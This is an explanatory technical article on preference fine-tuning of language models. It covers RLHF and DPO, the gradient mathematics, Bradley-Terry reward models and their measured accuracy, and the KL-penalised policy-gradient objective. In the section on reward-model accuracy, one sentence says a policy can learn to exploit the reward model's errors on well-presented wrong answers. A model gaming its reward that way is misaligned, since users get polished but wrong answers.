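# Preference fine-tuning with RLHF and DPO: how weight updates make preferred responses more likely

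## How a language model's probabilities are trained

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its main training so that it more often produces responses people prefer. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and have a person or another AI model pick the better of each pair. They turn these choices into a loss (a number that falls as the model improves) and change the model's weights to reduce it. The two dominant families of methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a scoring model. Both change the weights slightly to make some responses more probable and others less probable.

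### Tokens, logits and the probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on RLHF and post-training, describes the basic loop: the model takes the tokens so far, predicts the next one, and repeats. Prediction here means a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and vocabularies are large. The Korean model Solar Open 2 has 196,608 tokens, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). The network's last layer outputs one real number per token, the token's logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

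π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits leaves them unchanged. A token can therefore lose probability while its own logit stays the same, because another token's logit increased.

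To generate a response, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_T) to a prompt x is therefore a product over its tokens, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, set it out:

π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_θ(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

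Here θ stands for all the model's weights. Multiplying many token probabilities gives a tiny number. If the model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Practitioners therefore work with the log-probability, the sum of the logs of the token probabilities, which is about −44.6 in this case. Halving the probability of just one token, with the others unchanged, halves the probability of the whole response and lowers its log-probability by 0.69.

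Preference fine-tuning borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Zhao and colleagues call the text so far the state, the next token the action, and the finished response a trajectory. The policy, written π, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

### One gradient step

A loss L measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. Its gradient ∇L lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Gradient descent moves the weights the other way:

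θ ← θ − α∇L

The learning rate α scales each weight update. The model barely changes if α is too small, but too large a value moves the weights beyond the region where the gradient is a good approximation of how the objective changes.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the gradient for a single token under the usual cross-entropy loss, L = −Σ p_i log π_i, where p is the target distribution. With respect to the logits, the gradient is π − p. If the target in the toy example is the second token, then p = (0, 1, 0) and the gradient is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). If we treat the logits as the weights and take one step with α = 0.1, the probabilities become 0.638, 0.271 and 0.091. The second token's probability rises and the first's falls. The third token's probability also rises slightly, even though it wasn't the target and its logit fell, because the first token's logit fell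 further.

Developers rarely train large models with the plain update rule. Adam, for years the standard optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight by α times the first average divided by the square root of the second. This division cancels the gradient's scale, so a weight whose gradients are consistently a thousandth the size of another's still moves about as far. This makes α roughly the distance each weight moves per step, and multiplying the loss by a constant barely changes the updates.

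Those distances are very small in preference training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an open model from the research institute Ai2, reports testing DPO learning rates from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The best result came at 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the reinforcement learning that followed used 5 × 10⁻⁷. A rate that works well for one model may not work as well for another; OLMo 2 needed much higher rates than an earlier recipe built on Llama 3.1. Some newer runs replace Adam with Muon, which evens out the update across a whole weight matrix instead of weight by weight. *Motif 3* (2026) reports Muon rates falling from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ over one stage of training, though rates for different optimisers are not directly comparable.

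### What a step does to a given response

The log-probability of a response is a smooth function of the weights, so for a small change Δθ a first-order Taylor expansion gives

log π_{θ+Δθ}(y | x) ≈ log π_θ(y | x) + ⟨∇log π_θ(y | x), Δθ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) starts from the same expansion and puts the error at the order of the squared length of Δθ. Substituting the plain gradient step, Δθ = −α∇L, gives the rule on which much of the analysis of RLHF and DPO rests:

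Δ log π(y | x) ≈ −α ⟨∇log π(y | x), ∇L⟩

A response gains probability if the gradient of its log-probability points against the gradient of the loss, and loses probability if the two point the same way. In the toy example, the approximation gives a rise of 0.102 in the log-probability of the second token, close to the true rise of 0.100. It is less accurate for the larger step with α = 0.5, where it gives 0.51 and the true rise is 0.46. The Taylor expansion still holds for the Δθ that Adam or Muon produces, but this Δθ is no longer parallel to the gradient, so conclusions that assume it is parallel become approximate.

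Now let the loss be −log π(u | x), so that the step trains the model to produce one particular response u. The rule becomes

Δ log π(y | x) ≈ α ⟨∇log π(y | x), ∇log π(u | x)⟩

When y = u, the inner product is the squared length of a vector, so u becomes more likely if the step is small enough. For any other response, the inner product can have either sign. It is zero only if the two gradients do not overlap or their overlaps happen to cancel, which is rare because the network uses the same weights to compute every token of every response. Training on one response therefore usually changes the probabilities of others. The probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so the others lose in total what u gains, but the loss need not be spread evenly. A close paraphrase of u may well become more likely while an unrelated response becomes less likely. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables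 MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* proves that, to first order, training on u changes v by as much as training on v changes u, because an inner product is the same in either order.

Ren and Sutherland broke this influence into three factors, in a formula that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates. For training on a response y to a prompt x, the change in the log-probabilities at another prompt x′ is approximately

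−α · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example (π − p for imitation), so it sets the direction and strength of the push. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, compares how the weights affect the logits at the two prompts, and so measures how much of the push at x carries over to x′. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, including the effect each token's logit has on the other tokens' probabilities through the softmax.

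The split is useful because the factors behave differently over time. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the analysis to imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning. It uses images of handwritten digits to illustrate that K stays fairly stable during training while G keeps changing with the model's confidence. For language models, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly constant. The formula describes a single output token, but a response may contain several hundred, each with a different prefix. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* simplifies the problem by analyzing only the first token.

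### Imitation, and why comparisons followed it

Pretraining applies the gradient step to trillions of tokens of text, with the token that came next in the text as the target. The resulting model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. In Lambert's example, the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B is given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It completes the sentence with the name and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida.

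Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by imitation. Developers collect prompts with good responses y* and minimise

L_SFT = −Σ_t log π_θ(y*_t | x, y*₁, …, y*_{t−1})

which is just minus the log-probability of the demonstration. The SFT model is usually where preference training starts. Developers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model π_ref, and measure how far the policy has moved from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

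D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of how much higher their log-probability is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the toy step with α = 0.1, it is about 0.0019. Swapping the two models gives a different number, so the divergence is not a true distance, though people often call it one. In the direction written here, it grows quickly when the policy gives high probability to responses that were almost impossible under the reference model, and much less when the policy gives low probability to responses that were likely under the reference model.

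There are two reasons to train on preferences as well as demonstrations. The first is that judging responses is easier than writing demonstrations. Lambert gives the example of poetry, where it is easy to say which of two poems is better but hard to write a masterpiece. Similarly, people recognise a helpful response when they see one but cannot put helpfulness into a formula. The second reason is that L_SFT has a term for the good response but none for a bad one. During SFT, the change in a fluent wrong answer's probability depends on how its gradient overlaps with those of the demonstrations, and the probability may even rise. A comparison supplies a response whose probability should be lowered as well as one whose probability should be raised.

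There is some direct evidence that the contrast between preferred and rejected responses is itself useful for training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers of Ai2's Olmo 3 model had completions that no longer worked as training material on their own. They paired these with even worse completions and got a useful signal, on the theory that the gap within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the contents of an Olmo 3 preference set. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. Nobody judged those pairs individually; the developers assumed that the bigger model had written the better answer. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more covered multi-turn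 conversations.

### From Atari to specialist teachers

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used RLHF to train agents to play Atari games, based on people's preferences between segments of play. Lambert dates its first use on language models to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summarisation in 2020, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT established the three-stage pipeline that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as canonical: SFT, then training a reward model on comparisons, then optimising the policy against that reward model. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, replaced the last two stages with a single loss on pairs. It took little compute and was simple to run, and by 2024 it was the dominant method for preference-tuning open models.

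*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces later post-training recipes. Tülu 3, which Ai2 released in November 2024, used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code. DeepSeek's R1 then made large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers central to training, and preferences became one of several parts of the process. Olmo 3 kept Tülu 3's order in December 2025.

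In 2026 many developers changed their recipes again. They train several specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one final model. This model, the student, writes its own responses, and training adjusts its weights so that its probabilities at each token move towards those of the relevant specialist, the teacher. Lambert and Timbers trace the pattern to MiMo Flash v2 in January and give two reasons for it: training maths, code and agent tasks in one run eventually forces trade-offs between skills, and separate teams can build specialists in parallel. DeepSeek describes the same two stages for its V4 models. Motif 3 has seven specialists and Solar Open 2 has twelve. Neither Kimi K2.5 nor GLM-5 follows the pattern in the survey's account, and MAI-Thinking-1 merges its specialists by SFT on their outputs.

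These recipes still include preference training, usually for one specialist model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* lists human preference among its twelve domains. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes an "alignment teacher" trained mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. This teacher supervised 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second, which aimed at chat quality.

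The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection combined human and AI judgements to train a model it released in November. Every two weeks, people compared pairs of responses from the latest checkpoints on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators judging each pair. Because this was far too little data to train on directly, Reflection used the labels to calibrate AI judges. One of these judges supplied the reward during training by comparing each new response with a fixed response from another model. An AI model therefore made nearly all of the individual judgements, but people still defined the target.

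Other recipes train on preferences in a separate stage. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes an RLHF stage in which an AI judge compares every pair of responses sampled for a prompt. *Rufus-Air* (2026) ends with reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, using 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset. Its developers chose this over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's own responses. Closed developers publish less about their training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers who help through "preference selection" and describes post-training as aimed at the values in a written constitution. Its short account of the training process does not name an algorithm.

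When a model is distilled from a preference-trained teacher, the preference loss is applied to the teacher, and the preferences reach the student through the teacher's probabilities. During the merging stage, Beam's student received no reward on its own responses. It was trained only on the gap between its probabilities and a teacher's, and for conversational behaviour that teacher was always the preference-trained one. In Nemotron 3.5 Super, the update multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by log π_T − log π_S, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. The update raises the token's probability when this difference is positive and lowers it when the difference is negative.

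## From human comparisons to a reward score

Preference data cover only the responses that people have judged, but RLHF needs a score for any response. The reward model, a network usually built from the language model itself, takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs this score as a single number, r(x, y).

### Why people compare responses instead of scoring them

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers commonly train on rankings, although they can also ask people to score each response directly, for example from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). One reason for using rankings is that people use scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A harsh and a lenient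 annotator can still agree on which of two items is better. When the annotators compared items in pairs, their rankings agreed more closely, though the improvement was modest.

Lawyers showed a much larger difference. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated AI answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality and had practising attorneys assess them. The attorneys' comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for rubric scores. The better answer had a win rate of only 0.669 in single comparisons, so the high correlation depends on pooling many of them.

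Comparisons and ratings may also measure different things. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored both responses in a pair side by side. For 58% of 500 pairs, the resulting order was inconsistent with ratings of the same responses collected one at a time. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they see an alternative.

### Who supplies the labels

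For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The reward-model dataset had 33,000 training prompts, and the labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

AI models soon took over part of this work. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), people still labelled responses for helpfulness, but a language model supplied all the harmlessness labels. The researchers gave it the same comparison task as a multiple-choice question, with a written principle to apply, and trained a preference model on its answers. The preference model was more robust when they used several principles instead of one. In January 2026 Anthropic said that Claude uses its much longer constitution to produce training data, including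 rankings of possible responses.

Written criteria still require human judgement, because somebody has to choose them. *RubricBench* (2026) compared AI judges that wrote their own criteria with the same judges using criteria written by people. The judges did worse with their own criteria, and using more computation while judging did not close the gap.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score and makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the difference:

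P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by modelling a judge who perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the probability of picking a response is exactly the logistic function σ of the difference in true scores. In this model, disagreement between labellers is noise around a score they all share.

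Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model by removing the SFT model's final layer and training the network to output a single number instead of token logits. The loss for one pair is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's actual choice:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the reward model gives y⁺ a score of 1.2 and y⁻ a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers y⁺ is σ(0.8) = 0.690, and the loss is 0.371. The derivative of the loss is −0.310 with respect to the score of y⁺ and +0.310 with respect to the score of y⁻. If we treat the two scores as the weights, a gradient step with α = 0.5 raises the first by 0.155 to 1.355 and lowers the second by the same amount to 0.245. The predicted preference rises to 0.752 and the loss falls to 0.285.

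The size of the push, 0.310, is the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer. If the scores were reversed, the push would be 0.690 and the loss 1.171. If the model already scored the preferred response 4 points higher, the push would be only 0.018.

The average gradient of the loss is zero when the predicted preference matches the real one. If 75% of labellers prefer y⁺, the best gap between the scores is log 3, about 1.10. If all of them do, no finite gap is best, and the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. A pair with only one label has the same effect as a unanimous one, so in practice the gap is limited by conflicting labels on similar pairs or by the end of training. Ouyang and colleagues had a version of this problem when they shuffled all the comparisons together. Each response took part in up to K−1 separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single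 pass. Putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same batch solved the problem.

### Only differences within a prompt count

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the gap, the prediction, the loss and the gradient unchanged. Since labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt. For any function c,

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

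fits the comparisons exactly as well as r does. A score of 3 on a poetry prompt and 1 on a coding prompt therefore does not establish that the poem is better than the code.

Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the score of one reference response can make the reward unique. Practitioners use a weaker constraint. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted all scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and InstructGPT's developers did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. This sets one constant for the whole dataset, so the offsets between prompts still depend on what the network learned. The reliability of the gaps between scores also depends on how the comparisons link the responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that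 the number of labels needed depends on both how well the comparisons connect the responses and the size of the gaps. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of responses, we cannot tell from the data which group should score higher.

### How accurate reward models are

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To test the reward model on new people, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups, trained on data from four and tested on the fifth. The model predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy, so most of what it learned carried over to new labellers.

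A model that always predicts the majority choice can match a labeler's choice more often than two labelers agree with each other, so the 72.6% agreement rate is not a ceiling on accuracy. If we treat labels as independent draws, the best possible accuracy at that rate is between about 73% and 84%. The lower figure applies if some pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin flips, and the upper one if every pair is equally contested. InstructGPT's reward model may have been close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it.

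Newer benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by using pairs in which one response is clearly better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on picking the one good response out of four, where guessing gets 25%. The best model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at rejecting off-topic answers but 66.3% at checking whether responses followed precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter u.

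Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared another 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 with GPT-6 Astra, a general model that they asked for a verdict:

| Test | Skywork-Reward-V2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference pairs (RewardBench) | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| Pairs that test objective correctness (JudgeBench) | 71.1% | 93.1% |
| Pairs whose worse answer is more elaborately written (RM-Bench) | 70.6% | 90.1% |
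| Best of four responses (100 items from RewardBench 2) | 79.0% | 75.0% |

The small reward model is as good as the large judge when the text itself shows which answer is better. It falls about 20 points behind when judging requires working out the right answer, or when the wrong answer is better presented. A policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors on well-presented wrong answers.

Accuracy is often lower on real users' choices. *DualEval* (2026) checked two reward models against human votes on chatbot responses, excluding ties. The public model predicted the winner in 57.3% of coding pairs and 70.8% of maths pairs. The proprietary model did so in 73.9% of coding pairs and 87.5% of maths pairs. The samples were small, with 120 to 376 pairs per domain.

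### Testing the assumption

Under Bradley-Terry, two of the preference rates among three responses determine the third. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 0.85, the log of 0.7/0.3. The score gaps add up, so labellers must prefer A to C with log-odds of 1.69, which is 84% of the time. If the real figure is 70%, no set of scores fits all three rates, even though they consistently rank A above B and B above C. In general, an exact score exists only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons (*Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, 2026).

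Human choices are sometimes much less consistent, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites experiments on inconsistent human judgement going back to 1969. This can happen when a different quality decides each comparison. If 70% of choices favour the preferred response in each pair, and labellers see each pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair instead of 70%.

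Developers fit the model anyway. Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When the assumption fails, the scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons the developers chose to collect. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that the fit can reverse the ranking labellers would give with full attention.

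Pukdee and colleagues also show that the assumption holds by construction when the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two fixed sources. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the preferred source to its probability under the rejected source. The Olmo 3 pairs in which a large Qwen model's response is preferred to a small one's come close to this design. A reward model trained on them would fit Bradley-Terry well, but its score would reflect how much a response resembles the larger model's work. That score is a good measure of quality only where the larger model is better.

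A consistent labeller bias, such as a preference for familiar formats or short answers, also fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and becomes part of the score, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation project whose labellers liked summaries copied from the source text, while the researchers thought the resulting model's summaries were poor. In response, they gave their own labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers. Such training makes labels more consistent by teaching labellers the researchers' standard, which users may not share.

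### What one score averages away

Suppose 60% of people always want the detailed answer and 40% always want the short one. Their pooled labels look the same as if every person chose the detailed answer 60% of the time, and the score gap is 0.41 in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify such a mixture of tastes, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. The reward model gives each response only one score in any case, so the answer the majority prefers scores higher for everyone. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests predictions of individual users' preferences, even the best model scored below 76% in every domain.

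In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where the disagreement comes from by asking 21 AI judges to choose between responses and, separately, to compare them on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Nineteen of the judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, yet all 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 contested cases, agreeing 57.6% of the time on the winner and 92.8% on attributes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much each quality matters, but some is about which response has more of it. When two AI judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

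The right weights also vary between datasets. Cao and colleagues found that longer responses tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. Refitting only the attribute weights to each dataset raised the judges' average agreement with its labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports from early experiments that pooling datasets with opposite standards can do harm, because the reward model may then rely on superficial features such as text format.

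Bradley-Terry also gives ties no probability, and developers often discard near-equal pairs, so the reward model has little evidence about when two responses deserve similar scores. In a small human study in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), one annotator chose a tie and the other preferred a response in 63% of disagreements. When both annotators preferred a response, they mostly chose the same one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 human labels per item, found that reward models matched human ratings much less closely when responses were similar in quality or annotators disagreed.

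### Losses that assume less

The Rao-Kupper model from 1967 allows ties: the judge declares a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold a. The chance that y⁺ wins becomes σ(gap − a). With a = log 3, equal responses tie half the time, and the earlier pair with a gap of 0.8 gives a 43% chance of a win, 13% of a loss and 44% of a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds this model into DPO's loss. Adding tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse at translation and summarisation, but did not have this effect on the modified version.

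Other methods change the loss. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) penalises the squared distance between a fixed target and the gap between the two responses' scores, so training no longer pushes the scores apart without limit when all annotators agree on a pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each response. Both train the policy without a separate reward model. Neither can represent a cycle of preferences, because each still assigns one value to each response.

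Representing cycles requires a richer model. The intransitive Bradley-Terry model adds a cyclic part to the usual score difference. Nash learning from human feedback drops the score and looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy. This works even when preferences form a cycle, because the policy can mix A, B and C. Handling cycles means giving up the single number that made the reward model convenient. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that methods able to handle cycles in effect abandon reward modelling, and it keeps to scores because they dominate current practice.

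## RLHF: sampling responses and reinforcing those with high reward

In RLHF, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A gradient step then makes the responses that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Developers also penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model, because the scores become less reliable as responses differ more from those in the comparison data.

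### The objective and its exact solution

For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the penalty, and β sets how much it counts against the reward. Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its responses close to those the reward model saw in training. Without it, the policy that maximizes this objective would always give the highest-scoring response, even if that score was a mistake.

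Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The reference model's average reward is 0.7, and its KL penalty is zero. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.2), or 1.61. With β = 1, its reward minus the penalty is 0.39, which is worse than the reference model's 0.7. The best policy gives C more often than the reference model does, but still sometimes gives A or B.

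We can find it exactly. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = −β E_{y∼π}[log π(y | x) − log(π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The expression inside the second logarithm is positive, but it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum Z(x) turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

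J(π) = β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence in the second is smallest when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives this proof, and *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits the result to earlier work, including a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal.

With β = 1, the three responses have weights of 0.5, 0.3 × e = 0.815 and 0.2 × e² = 1.478. Dividing each by their sum, 2.793, gives the second row of this table:

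| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

The solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(reward gap/β). Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(reward gap) is the odds that a labeller prefers the first response. If labellers prefer one response three to one, its odds against the other triple when β = 1. Halving β squares the factor, so the odds grow ninefold. Comparisons don't determine the constant that could be added to every reward for a prompt, but this does no harm because the constant cancels out of the reward gap.

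Values of β used in practice are much smaller. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) used 0.05, at which a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The exact solution would then almost always give the top-scoring response. Developers usually train for only a few passes over the prompts, so the learning rate and the number of steps also determine how far the policy moves.

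Nobody can compute π* directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁵⁹ sequences of 200 tokens. Developers therefore use gradient steps to move the weights towards the solution.

### The policy gradient

In SFT the text is fixed and the loss is a smooth function of the weights, so the gradient is easy to compute. In RLHF the policy samples the text one token at a time. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the sampled tokens the same, but occasionally changes one. The reward therefore stays constant or jumps, so its derivative through the sampled text is zero or undefined.

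The average reward, however, is smooth. It is the sum Σ_y π(y) r(y), in which only the probabilities depend on the weights. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), its gradient is

∇E[r] = Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y) = E_{y∼π}[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

This is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it from a sample of them. The estimate uses only the reward's numerical value, so the reward model doesn't have to be differentiable.

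We can also subtract any baseline b that does not depend on the response:

∇E[r] = E_{y∼π}[(r(y) − b) ∇log π(y)]

Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the gradient estimate on average, because the average of ∇log π(y) is Σ_y ∇π(y), the gradient of a sum that always equals one. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) explains that the baseline reduces noise. If the three rewards were 100, 101 and 102, the estimate without a baseline would push up every sampled response by about the same amount, and the effect of the small differences in reward would show only after many samples. With the average reward of 100.7 as the baseline, the pushes are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. The difference r − b is called the response's advantage.

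For one sampled response, the update is the SFT update multiplied by the advantage. This makes the response more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below it. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, samples responses, scores them, and applies this update.

In the three-response example, let each response have its own logit and treat the logits as the weights. Sampling response u changes the logit of y in proportion to A(u) × (1 − π(y)) if y = u, and −A(u) × π(y) otherwise, where A is the advantage. Averaging over all the responses that the policy might draw gives a simple result, which Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use to work out which responses gain probability:

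expected change in the logit of y ∝ π(y) × A(y)

- A: 0.5 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.35
- B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.09
- C: 0.2 × (2 − 0.7) = 0.26

With a learning rate of 1, this step changes the probabilities to 0.375, 0.349 and 0.276 and raises the average reward from 0.70 to 0.90.

To include the KL penalty in the same formula, we replace r(y) with the penalised reward r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Differentiating the logarithm adds a term, but it averages to zero. The penalty has no effect on the first step, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and every log-ratio is zero, but it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. At π* with β = 1, the penalised reward is 1.03 for A, B and C, so every advantage is zero and so is the average gradient.

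### Why rare good responses gain slowly

The factor π(y) in the expected logit change means that a response's influence depends on how often the policy already produces it. With the same rewards but starting probabilities of 0.30 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.01 for C, the average reward is 0.71, and the logit changes are −0.213 for A, 0.200 for B and 0.013 for C. C has the highest reward, but B's logit rises about fifteen times as much. After a step with a learning rate of 1, B's probability rises from 69% to 77%, while C's falls from 1% to 0.92% even though its logit rose.

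The update is strong when the policy draws C, but it draws C only once in a hundred times, and the other draws move probability to B. Using exact gradients instead of samples does not help, because the formula is already the exact average.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. In their setting, the responses have no overlapping features, and one is best, one is mediocre and the rest are bad. If the best response is rare enough at the start, the policy first puts almost all its probability on the mediocre one. The gradient then nearly vanishes because little probability remains on anything else. In a simulation with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the policy stalled in this way. When the mediocre response's reward was lowered from 0.8 to −1, the policy moved straight to the best response, which shows that a reward error can speed up learning.

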